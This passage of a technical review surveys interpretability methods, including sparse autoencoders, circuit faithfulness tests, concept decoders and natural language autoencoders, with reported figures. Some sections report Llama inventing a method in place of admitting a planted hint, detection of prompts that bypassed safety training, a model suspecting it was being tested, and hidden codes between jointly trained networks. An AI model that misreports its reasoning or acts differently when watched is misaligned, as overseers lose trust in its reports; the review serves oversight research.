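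where Q picks out the directions that are supposed to carry the result of the upper check and I is the identity matrix. With activations (3, 1) for the first question and (5, 4) for the second, and a Q that picks out only the first number, the result is (5, 1). The score is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

Applying this to XNN would take an extra step, because changing an x-feature's value changes XNN's estimate but does not affect VGG19. Researchers would have to find a change in VGG19's activations that alters one x-feature and leaves the others the same, then check whether VGG19's logit changes by the amount XNN predicts.

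Researchers disagree about how far to trust such swaps. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a swap can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use, creating an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that even good explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

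### Do good scores carry over to new data?

Much of the recent evidence comes from studies of circuits, which are small sets of a language model's components and connections that researchers believe carry out a task. To score a circuit, researchers replace the signals outside it, for example with activations from another prompt, and compare the output with the intact model's. Like an explanation network, a circuit is a simplified copy that has to reproduce the original's behaviour.

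Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits found by the same method. They checked whether the circuit with the better faithfulness score also reproduced more of the model's answers on new prompts from the same task. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, it reproduced fewer. The scores still identified the better circuit much more often than chance, and in the pairs where they didn't, the better-scoring circuit was only one or two percentage points worse on average. When the researchers replaced the signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the better-scoring circuit was worse in 38 to 44 percent of pairs.

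Replacing signals outside a circuit also disturbs the components inside it, because they depend on those signals. A circuit can therefore score well by tolerating the replacements. Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the original signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 of them. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals per pair but confirmed each correction on separate prompts, so most of the corrections are unlikely to be due to chance. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes more generally the choices behind such conflicting rankings, including which comparisons a test makes and how it combines the results.

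Scores carry over less well when the task itself varies. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found circuits for different versions of the same task and tested each on the other versions. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions, both circuits worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

In one task, a model is given a list of objects in boxes and has to identify what a particular box contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour.

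A high score also doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit using an equal mix of box questions and additions. It scored 0.70 on the box questions and 0.92 on the additions, at least as well as the circuits found for each task separately. Each of those separate circuits failed on the other task, so the mixed circuit evidently combined two mechanisms. XNN's woodpecker feature similarly combined red spots and stripes.

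Intervention results can also change with the data. When Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their bracket networks to attend equally to all earlier positions, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average. The effects on new strings were often large, and their correlation with the effects on familiar strings was 0.24. A component that appears unnecessary in testing may matter on other data.

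Li and colleagues had more success predicting the networks' behaviour by looking for attention heads that distinguished positions where too many brackets had already closed. Networks with heads that did this on familiar strings usually applied the nesting rule to new ones. But disabling one type of head that showed this pattern made the networks follow the rule better, so the pattern predicted the behaviour without producing it. They could find this link because they had 270 networks to compare, which nobody has for a large model.

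Attention is not always so informative. Chlenski and colleagues found that average attention patterns were very similar across open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how another model's answers changed when text was deleted.

Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that intervention tests can help with new data. They used these tests to predict whether the language model Llama-3-8B would answer new questions correctly. For each new question, they took the activations for a hypothesised step, inserted them as the model processed questions it had already answered correctly, and checked whether its answers changed as the hypothesis predicted. The more often the answers changed as predicted, the more likely the model was to answer the new question correctly.

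This table compares the method with two others on the price task, first with dollar signs and then with lira signs. The figures are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Basis for predicting correctness | Dollar prices | Lira prices |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its first words | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Interchange interventions | 0.907 | 0.856 |

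The trained classifier was the best of the three on familiar prices but lost most of its advantage over chance when the currency changed. The intervention method lost little and was the best in eight of ten such tests across five tasks. However, it needs a good hypothesis about how the model solves the task. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the researchers knew little about the mechanism, it did no better than the model's confidence.

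Features with higher intervention scores generally gave better predictions, but not near the top of the scale. Some features in early layers had almost perfect intervention scores but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes those features easily whether or not its final answer is right.

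## Sparse autoencoders: features learned without reference to a decision

Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder to find features to intervene on. The autoencoder reconstructs each activation from a few features in a large dictionary, and its training doesn't use any class, logit or answer.

Researchers usually build sparse autoencoders because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has units. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the features remain distinguishable because few are present at once. A single unit may then respond to several unrelated features, which the autoencoder's dictionary is supposed to separate.

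### Rebuilding activations from a few directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a list of activations *x*, an encoder computes the features' activations *z*, and a decoder turns them back into an estimate *x̂*:

*z* = σ(W_enc *x* + *b*_enc),

*x̂* = W_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In the original version, σ sets negative numbers to zero (a function called ReLU), and training minimises

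average of [ ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × sum of |*z*| ].

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss, and the sum is an L1 penalty, which pushes most features to zero. The Top-K version doesn't need this penalty because its σ keeps only the K largest values.

Suppose a network has only two activations and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) are 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. The L1 penalty favours the third direction because 5 is less than 3 + 4. If the encoder takes the dot product of each direction with the activations, it gets 3, 4 and 5. Top-K with K = 1 keeps the 5 and rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. With the L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the third feature is 4.95, slightly too low to rebuild (3, 4) exactly, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction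 error.

Like a sparse autoencoder, XNN reconstructs activations, but its features are also trained to match a logit. When training left out that requirement, the features failed to reproduce the logit. A sparse autoencoder has far more features to hold information that might matter to a decision. A typical one for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 16,384 features and uses 64 at a time. XNN has five per class, and all five can be active on every image.

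Because a sparse autoencoder learns its features without reference to a decision, one dictionary can serve any question about a layer, whereas XNN needs new features for each class. But the dictionary's thousands of features have to be named, usually by language models. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description. A model given only the description then predicts which other passages activate the feature. The auto-interp score measures how well it predicts them.

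### Connecting the features to a decision

The dictionary does not specify how much each feature counts towards a decision. If the layer comes directly before the logits, this is easy to work out. With logit weights W, and leaving out constants,

W *x̂* = (W W_dec) *z*,

so a feature's weight is W multiplied by its direction. In the example, logit weights of 2 and −1 give the three features weights of 2, −1 and 0.4. The third feature, at 5, contributes 2.0, which equals 2 × 3 − 1 × 4. If the reconstruction is imperfect, the logit is off by W times whatever is missing. The reconstruction loss treats all directions alike, so it may sacrifice a small component that matters a great deal to the logit.

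XNNTab, a separate system from Oregon State's XNN, applies this to tables of data. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) first train an ordinary network, for example to predict from age, education and similar facts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then train a sparse autoencoder with 64 features on the network's last 32 activations. They refit the decision weights to use the rebuilt activations, then multiply the decoder and the decision weights as above.

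To label a feature, they collect the training rows that activate it above 0.75 and have an algorithm search for a simple rule that picks out only such rows. They keep the rule that covers the most. These are three of the results for the income data:

| Rule | Rows that strongly activate the feature | Of these, rows the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 76% |
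| Capital gain above 34,569 | 212 | 72% |
| Female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 978 | 24% |

A person who fits the last rule should activate the feature, but three quarters of the rows that activate it don't fit the rule, so a reader who takes the rule as the feature's meaning will misunderstand most of its activations.

The explanations are also long. On average, 30 of the 64 features exceed the threshold for each person, so a reader has about 30 rules to consider. Some rules are nearly the same. Three describe unmarried people with little education and differ mainly in the age limit (37, 34 or 31). Elhadri and colleagues plan to prune such duplicates.

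XNNTab was 85.0 percent accurate on incomes, the same as the ordinary network. On a second task, predicting which customers would leave a bank, it scored 86.1 percent against the network's 86.0. A plain decision tree reached 85.1 percent on incomes, although Elhadri and colleagues say that XNNTab outperforms interpretable models. XNNTab beat the tree there only on macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight (0.795 against 0.787). Like the sparse layer of Wong and colleagues, XNNTab is a new classifier fitted to the correct labels, so its decisions may differ from the original network's.

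For a layer deeper inside a network, no single multiplication connects a feature to the output. To relate the two, researchers have to either change the feature and run the rest of the network, or train the features from the start to predict behaviour, as Predictive Concept Decoders do.

### Do the same features come back?

If a dictionary lists the features a network uses, a second training run should recover them. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two Top-K autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. The researchers matched the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if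 both methods gave it the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of the features were shared.

When sparse autoencoders with 131,000 features were trained on Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than Top-K ones.

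A language model scored the descriptions of shared features higher on average, but some unshared features also scored well. A feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, although its nearest counterpart in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A feature with a good description may therefore not appear in another run.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable evidence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. This figure doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different and the test compared only decoder directions.

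The features that kept reappearing also contributed most to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions of the next word. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of these stable features, then sets of unstable ones four times as large, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features did much less damage to both. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11.3 percent for stable ones, so many unstable features respond to fragments of spelling.

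Although the unstable features differed between runs, together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, so they were not pure noise. The instability may therefore matter little for summarising what a layer mostly does. It is more worrying for anyone searching the dictionary for a rare behaviour, since rarely active features are the least likely to reappear in another run.

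The amount of training data also matters. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues published *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with reference autoencoders trained on 500 million. They used four types of autoencoder and three language models, and the table shows two of the types on Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a variant of Top-K that picks the strongest features across a batch of inputs. "Same counterpart" means that the encoder and decoder directions both point to the same reference feature, and "strict match" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

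| Training tokens | ReLU: same counterpart | ReLU: strict match | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, and more data did not consistently raise auto-interp scores. A researcher could not have told from either measure that 98 percent of the BatchTopK features were still far from their final directions. Two features with the same counterpart are not necessarily similar. In one such pair, a language model described one feature as medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other as mathematical expressions and code.

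Even the strict matches may overstate what independent runs would share. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With tens of thousands of features, this is very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights.

### Features that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder that scores well has learned anything meaningful. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 percent of the variation. Top-K autoencoders recovered 43 percent of the true directions, but the other three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

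They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions partly fixed at random values. In one version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version had an auto-interp score of 0.88, against 0.90 for full training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It did as well as full training on a test of causal editing, in which researchers swap features to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing its answer about which language people speak in Paris.

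Training can still change these directions a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point. Versions with a completely fixed encoder or decoder did clearly worse. They reproduced about 60 percent of the variation, against 85 percent with full training, and scored around 0.6 on causal editing, against 0.72 to 0.74. With a fixed encoder, only about 30 percent of the features had auto-interp scores above 0.7.

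Training therefore improves the features, but the usual scores barely distinguish full training from heavily restricted training. The researchers call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Descriptions that don't fit

A description based on passages that activate a feature can miss similar passages that don't activate it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) looks for such passages by having GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, then measuring how many activate the feature. The prompt includes the examples but no description, so a badly worded description cannot explain why a text fails to activate the feature.

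In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the tested features had auto-interp scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The other 94 percent or so activated on more than half, which is a fairly lenient test. Larger dictionaries did worse, with average rates of 0.85 to 0.87 for a million features and 0.92 to 0.94 for 65,000. One known cause is that a specific feature can displace a general one. If "algebra" is active, a sparse autoencoder can use one fewer feature by leaving "mathematics" off.

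To check that the texts were fair, annotators rated them without knowing where each came from. They judged 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of further real examples. The check covered 102 texts, and the annotators included at least one of the researchers. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude rare features and those that depend on longer passages, which together made up 79 percent of the features in the largest dictionaries.

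A feature can also respond to things its description leaves out. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, January 2026) examined published dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the descriptions. A feature described as "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers turned the feature down and gave Llama a sentence about a funeral, it wrote "casket" where it had written "coffin" before. A feature described as being about climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.

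They also found five coffee features in a single layer and wrote ten words or phrases to match each feature's description. The intended feature responded more strongly than the others on only two of the five lists. On the list for coffee's cultural significance, the intended feature scored 1.09, while a feature for coffee in general scored 4.16. The descriptions are therefore a poor guide to which feature to choose.

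Other features worked well. A coffee feature responded to the topic in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples and judged the results themselves, so the study shows that such failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

### Features that change the output as expected

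The problem in the coffin example might be the description more than the feature. The feature is in one of the last layers, just before the language model outputs its next token, so it would make sense for the feature to promote "coff".

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for a feature's function directly in the model's weights. They multiply the feature's decoder direction by the weights that produce the model's logits to find which tokens the feature promotes. They count a feature as token-related if its top tokens are similar in both spelling and the model's representation, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that met these criteria rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50 percent in the last.

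They then switched off token-related features, each on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's main token. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer, the change was larger for the token-related feature than for a comparable feature without a clear set of tokens. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the token-related features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. This is the best evidence here that some features have the effect a reader would expect, and it doesn't depend on a language model's assessment.

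However, only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models were classified as token-related. That share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples. The remaining features may do something else, such as directing attention, and a list of promoted tokens would not explain them.

### Who judges whether a feature makes sense

Most of the evidence about what the features mean comes from language models, which wrote or scored the descriptions in the studies by Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues, and Korznikov and colleagues. Llama-3-70B checked Liu and Deng's classification. An algorithm generates XNNTab's rules, and nobody tested whether people could use them. Apart from the small check by Tian and colleagues, only one of these studies had people rate features by a fixed procedure.

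*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, September 2026) adapted the auto-interp score to vision networks. The study divided each image into 16 patches, and one model described each patch in words. A language model, Gemma, then inferred from five images what a feature responded to and predicted its activation on the patches of ten others. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

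To check Gemma against people, the researchers gave 21 participants the same task for two features from a network that had processed bird photographs. One feature responded to branches and the other to water. The 16 participants with usable answers averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for Gemma. Across 14 images, the correlation between people's scores and Gemma's was 0.62 (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is weak support for using Gemma in place of people, especially as branches and water are easy to recognise and most features are probably harder.

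The main experiment covered 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. All reproduced at least 89 percent of the variation in the activations, but their average auto-interp scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. The scores may be low partly because many of these autoencoders were hardly sparse. The ReLU versions had about half of their 12,288 features active at once, and the Top-K versions a fifth. Vague descriptions of the patches could also have lowered the scores.

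The auto-interp score did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures, including one based on the similarity between the images that most activate a feature. In one comparison on bird photographs, the autoencoder's features were more interpretable than the vision network's own units by auto-interp score (0.35 against 0.28) but less interpretable by image similarity (0.050 against 0.060).

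Features can also be checked without a language model by comparing them with concepts that people have marked in images. Chiaburu and colleagues cite work by Klotz and colleagues (2026) that does this on bird photographs and everyday scenes, and they report that guiding features towards annotated concepts benefits interpretability. As with any fixed vocabulary, this check is limited, because annotations cannot confirm a feature that nobody thought to label.

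## Explanation networks for language models' activations

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train features from the start to help predict what a language model does, instead of training a sparse autoencoder and relating its features to behaviour afterwards. Transluce, the research lab where they work, released the paper in December 2025, and the machine learning conference ICML listed it in 2026.

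The decision network is the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The explanation network consists of an encoder, which turns Llama's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, which is also a language model. The decoder receives this list and a question in ordinary English, such as whether Llama is assuming that the user is a woman, and writes an answer. Unlike XNN, this design is meant to answer many different questions about what Llama is doing.

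### Sixteen concepts per token

For each token, the encoder computes

*a*′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc *a* + *b*_enc),

where *a* is the list of 4,096 activations at layer 15. W_enc has 32,768 rows, one for each concept in the dictionary. TopK keeps the 16 largest results. W_emb turns these 16 numbers back into a list of 4,096, which the decoder receives as if it were a word.

This is almost the formula for a Top-K sparse autoencoder, except that *a*′ does not have to resemble the original activations and can be anything that helps the decoder.

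The bottleneck is sparse in that few concepts are active on any one token. A 20-token message can still have 320 active concepts, each with its own strength, so the list is short only when read one token at a time.

The encoder never receives the question. If it did, it could compute the answer and switch on a concept that meant "yes", much as XNN's x-feature could copy the logit and a selector could signal a digit through its choice of corner. Instead, it has to produce concepts that are useful for many questions. It is also a single linear step, so it has little capacity to reason, unlike XNN's encoder, which has hidden layers. But the encoder and decoder learn together, and a concept's strength can still carry information that its description leaves out.

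### Training on web text, then on questions

In the first training stage, the researchers cut passages of web text into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama reads the first two. The encoder receives the activations for the second stretch, and the decoder has to predict the third, *s*₁ to *s*₁₆, one token at a time. Training minimises

− sum over *t* of log p(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, encoded activations).

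The decoder never receives the first two stretches, so all its information about them must come through the concepts. The tokens so far serve as the question and the next token as the answer, so any web text can be used as training data.

In the first stage, the decoder learns to predict the text that actually came next, whereas XNN learns to match its decision network's output. The concepts therefore encode information in Llama's activations that helps predict text, whether or not Llama uses it. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match Llama's own predictions, but the results were slightly worse.

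In the second stage, which is about Llama's behaviour, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder on conversations in which Llama has assumed something about the user, such as marital status, together with a question about that assumption. The dataset, SynthSys, includes only conversations in which Llama's answers to several questions were consistent with the assumption. The researchers trained on 78 attributes and kept two, gender and age, for testing.

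TopK has an awkward side effect, because a concept that is never among the top 16 gets no training signal and stays unused. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts dropped out in this way. To revive them, the researchers add the loss

− (ε / 500) × sum of W_*i* · *a*,

where W_*i* is concept *i*'s row in W_enc. The sum runs over 500 concepts that have not been active in the last million tokens, chosen because they have the largest dot products with the current activations. Reducing this loss turns each of their directions slightly towards *a*. For example, a concept with direction (0.5, 0.2) has a dot product of 1.7 with activations of (3, 1). Adding a tenth of the activations to the direction gives (0.8, 0.3) and a dot product of 2.7, so the concept is more likely to reach the top 16 when similar activations occur again. (The actual steps are much smaller, as ε is 0.0001.)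 With this loss, over 90 percent of the concepts stayed in use.

### Readability stops improving

Huang and colleagues measured the auto-interp scores of 400 randomly chosen concepts after training on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. The scores rose, then began to level off between 72 and 144 million. With less than 36 million tokens, the concepts scored higher than the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the same data. With more, sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook them. Sparse autoencoders with 16 active features improved at a similar rate to the concept decoder, so those with 50 gained their lead by using three times as many features per token. Allowing more active concepts did not help the concept decoder in preliminary tests.

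To find the cause, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders to preserve Llama's predictions instead of its activations. These also levelled off, which suggests that training on predictions is responsible. The researchers think this objective may be too easy to provide enough training signal. Features trained to predict text were no more readable than features trained only to rebuild activations.

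"Readable" here means readable by a language model, since nobody asked people to use the concepts. In one conversation where Llama inferred that the user was male, the researchers list two relevant concepts, one described as being about the token "Jeff" and the other about the name "Luis". A person might guess that the link is male names, but neither description includes this.

### Questions about users, hints and injected concepts

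On the held-out questions about gender and age, the concept decoder with little training did much worse than LatentQA, an earlier method whose decoder receives the full activations. From 36 million training tokens onwards, it did about as well, so the 16 concepts per token carried enough information for these questions. A decoder trained with the frozen features of a sparse autoencoder did poorly, so learning the concepts together with the decoder helped considerably.

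The second test checked whether the decoders could reveal a hidden hint. The researchers asked Llama for prime numbers it had not memorised, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th, and included the answer in the message as a "top-secret shortcut". When they then asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever method. The decoders revealed the hint far more often. The best results came from a decoder that was given the full activations, with the bottleneck removed after training, and LatentQA was a close second. Neither method's answers can be traced to a list of concepts. With 16 concepts per token, the decoder had some success only after training on 72 million tokens.

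The words "top-secret shortcut" were also in the message whose activations the decoder received. A decoder that recovered those words could answer correctly without detecting how Llama used them. Llama did need the hint here, so the answer was true, but the test does not show that the decoder could tell a hint Llama used from one it ignored.

The third test is less open to this objection. The researchers took the difference between Llama's activations on a paragraph about a concept, such as oceans, and on an unrelated paragraph, and added it to the activations for the message "Hi.", which contains no clue to the concept. Across 58 concepts, their decoder named something directly relevant much more often than LatentQA or Llama itself, and with enough training it did as well with the bottleneck as without. But when they compared the two dictionaries directly, the sparse autoencoder's had more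 features with relevant descriptions. The concept decoder was also better on average than LatentQA or direct questioning at recognising when a prompt had bypassed Llama's safety training, but its results varied greatly with the kind of prompt. GPT-5-mini, another language model, judged the answers in all these tests except the multiple-choice questions about users.

### A legal concept in 48 of 50 refusals

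The bottleneck should make the decoder's answers auditable, because anyone can look up which concepts were active when it wrote something surprising. Huang and colleagues tested this on 50 harmful requests that Llama refused, typically citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. For 48 of the 50 requests, one of the most active concepts had a description that included "mentions of legal or formal contexts". The researchers regard this agreement as independent evidence of legal concerns in Llama's representations, because a separate process produced the descriptions.

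That description is very loose. It lists full stops first, and also covers circumstances of responsibility and references to future events. A concept that responds to full stops might be active on almost any request.

The missing figure is how often the concept is active in refusals that have nothing to do with legal concerns. Suppose that before looking at the concepts, someone thinks it equally likely that a particular refusal did or did not involve legal concerns. Suppose also that the concept is active in 96 percent of refusals that did. This table shows how far finding the concept active should change that person's mind:

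| How often the concept is active in other refusals | Factor by which the odds rise | New probability of legal concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 10% | 9.6 | 91% |
| 1% | 96 | 99% |

To count as strong evidence, the concept would have to be active in no more than about a tenth of the other refusals. An average concept would easily meet this threshold, because only 16 of 32,768 concepts are active at a time, so it appears on one token in 2,048. But a concept that is active in 48 of 50 requests is clearly not average for this kind of text, and the reason still needs to be established.

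The reason may be that most of the requests concerned crimes. Llama could represent a request as illegal without liability causing the refusal. Testing harmless questions about crime, such as one about a famous robbery, would show whether the topic alone activates the concept. The rate among refusals of legal but unwise requests would be closer to the one the calculation needs.

The researchers also looked for a matching concept after seeing the decoder's answers. Several concepts are probably active on nearly all of 50 similarly worded requests, and if one of them is described as relating to danger or safety, it supports Llama's own explanation just as well. The legal concept also doesn't account for the decoder's answers. If "about half" means 25 of the 50 requests, the concept was active on at least 23 of the 25 for which the decoder did not mention liability.

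A second audit has better support. Llama often gets decimal comparisons wrong, answering, for example, that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30 percent of its answers about such questions, and date-related concepts were among the most active over 90 percent of the time. These figures have the same problem, since 9.11 looks like a date whether or not Llama makes a mistake. But Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing Llama's date-related units corrected the errors. A similar intervention on the legal concept would show whether it affects refusals.

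### Explanations written as prose

A list of concepts can only express what is in the dictionary. In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described a method that uses ordinary text as the bottleneck. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the decision network. The verbaliser receives the activations for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The reconstructor receives only this text and has to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average of

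‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where *h* is the original list of activations and *ĥ* the rebuilt one. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus this average divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If those two averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser is harder to train because the error cannot be backpropagated through a choice of words. It therefore writes several texts for the same activations, and reinforcement learning makes the texts that led to better reconstructions more likely.

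This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To get the verbaliser to start in plain English, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at that point. They trained the verbaliser to imitate these descriptions before reinforcement learning. Without this step, some early runs ended in garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's guesses introduce unknown biases. After this initial training, the reconstruction explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and further training raised this to 0.6 to 0.8.

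The method has helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's texts mentioned that language long before the model switched to it, in one case before any obvious clue in the message. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers, and they later found such examples in the data. The discovery is good evidence for the method because it can be checked without trusting the verbaliser's texts.

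The researchers also tested some texts by editing them. At the end of the first line of a poem, the verbaliser's text indicated that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. About half of the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though some of the lines came out oddly.

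### False details and suspected tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts contain many false statements and that training did not reduce the rate of these errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a specific source that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that appeared once. They therefore recommend reading the texts for themes and giving more weight to repeated statements.

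All these checks concern statements about the passage, which anyone can compare with the passage. But people use the method to learn what the model believes, and there is no record of those beliefs to check statements about them against.

The researchers approached this problem indirectly when they looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. For each conversation, they generated texts at 50 random tokens of the model's response and flagged the conversation if any of the texts referred to a test. Unlike Huang and colleagues with the legal concept, they measured a base rate. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 percent of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

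Two out of 50 is a very imprecise base rate, compatible with anything from under 1 to about 14 percent, so a rate just above 5 percent means little. Experiments gave stronger evidence: the rate rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. It also tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. The rate therefore seems to follow the model's suspicion that it is being tested, but the researchers do not claim that it measures how strong the suspicion is.

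### Identifying an activation is not describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify the activations. In their hypothetical example, the verbaliser writes "Paris" whenever a passage is about Rome and "Rome" whenever it is about Paris. The reconstructor learns the swap and rebuilds the activations perfectly, though every text is wrong. This resembles the encoding in jointly trained selectors, except that the code consists of fluent English sentences.

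Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, and the gap did not widen during training. Codes based on exact wording or order are therefore unlikely. The tests can't detect the swap of Paris and Rome, because a faithful paraphrase or translation preserves false statements too.

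In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this second kind in small artificial systems where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on false wording. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, the share of this wording that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true statements kept their effect. The false wording had therefore been a private code between the two networks originally trained together. Replacing the reconstructor is a better test for such codes than paraphrasing.

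Dingeto found a different problem in a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. Its reconstructions evidently depended on the general topic of the texts, and most of the details made little difference. He changed 1,517 specific statements one at a time, for example by replacing a name, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. The texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only about 2 percent of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05.

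Dingeto calls the 2 percent a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28 percent of the time. If the main test misses a similar share, the true figure would be 7 or 8 percent, which is still low.

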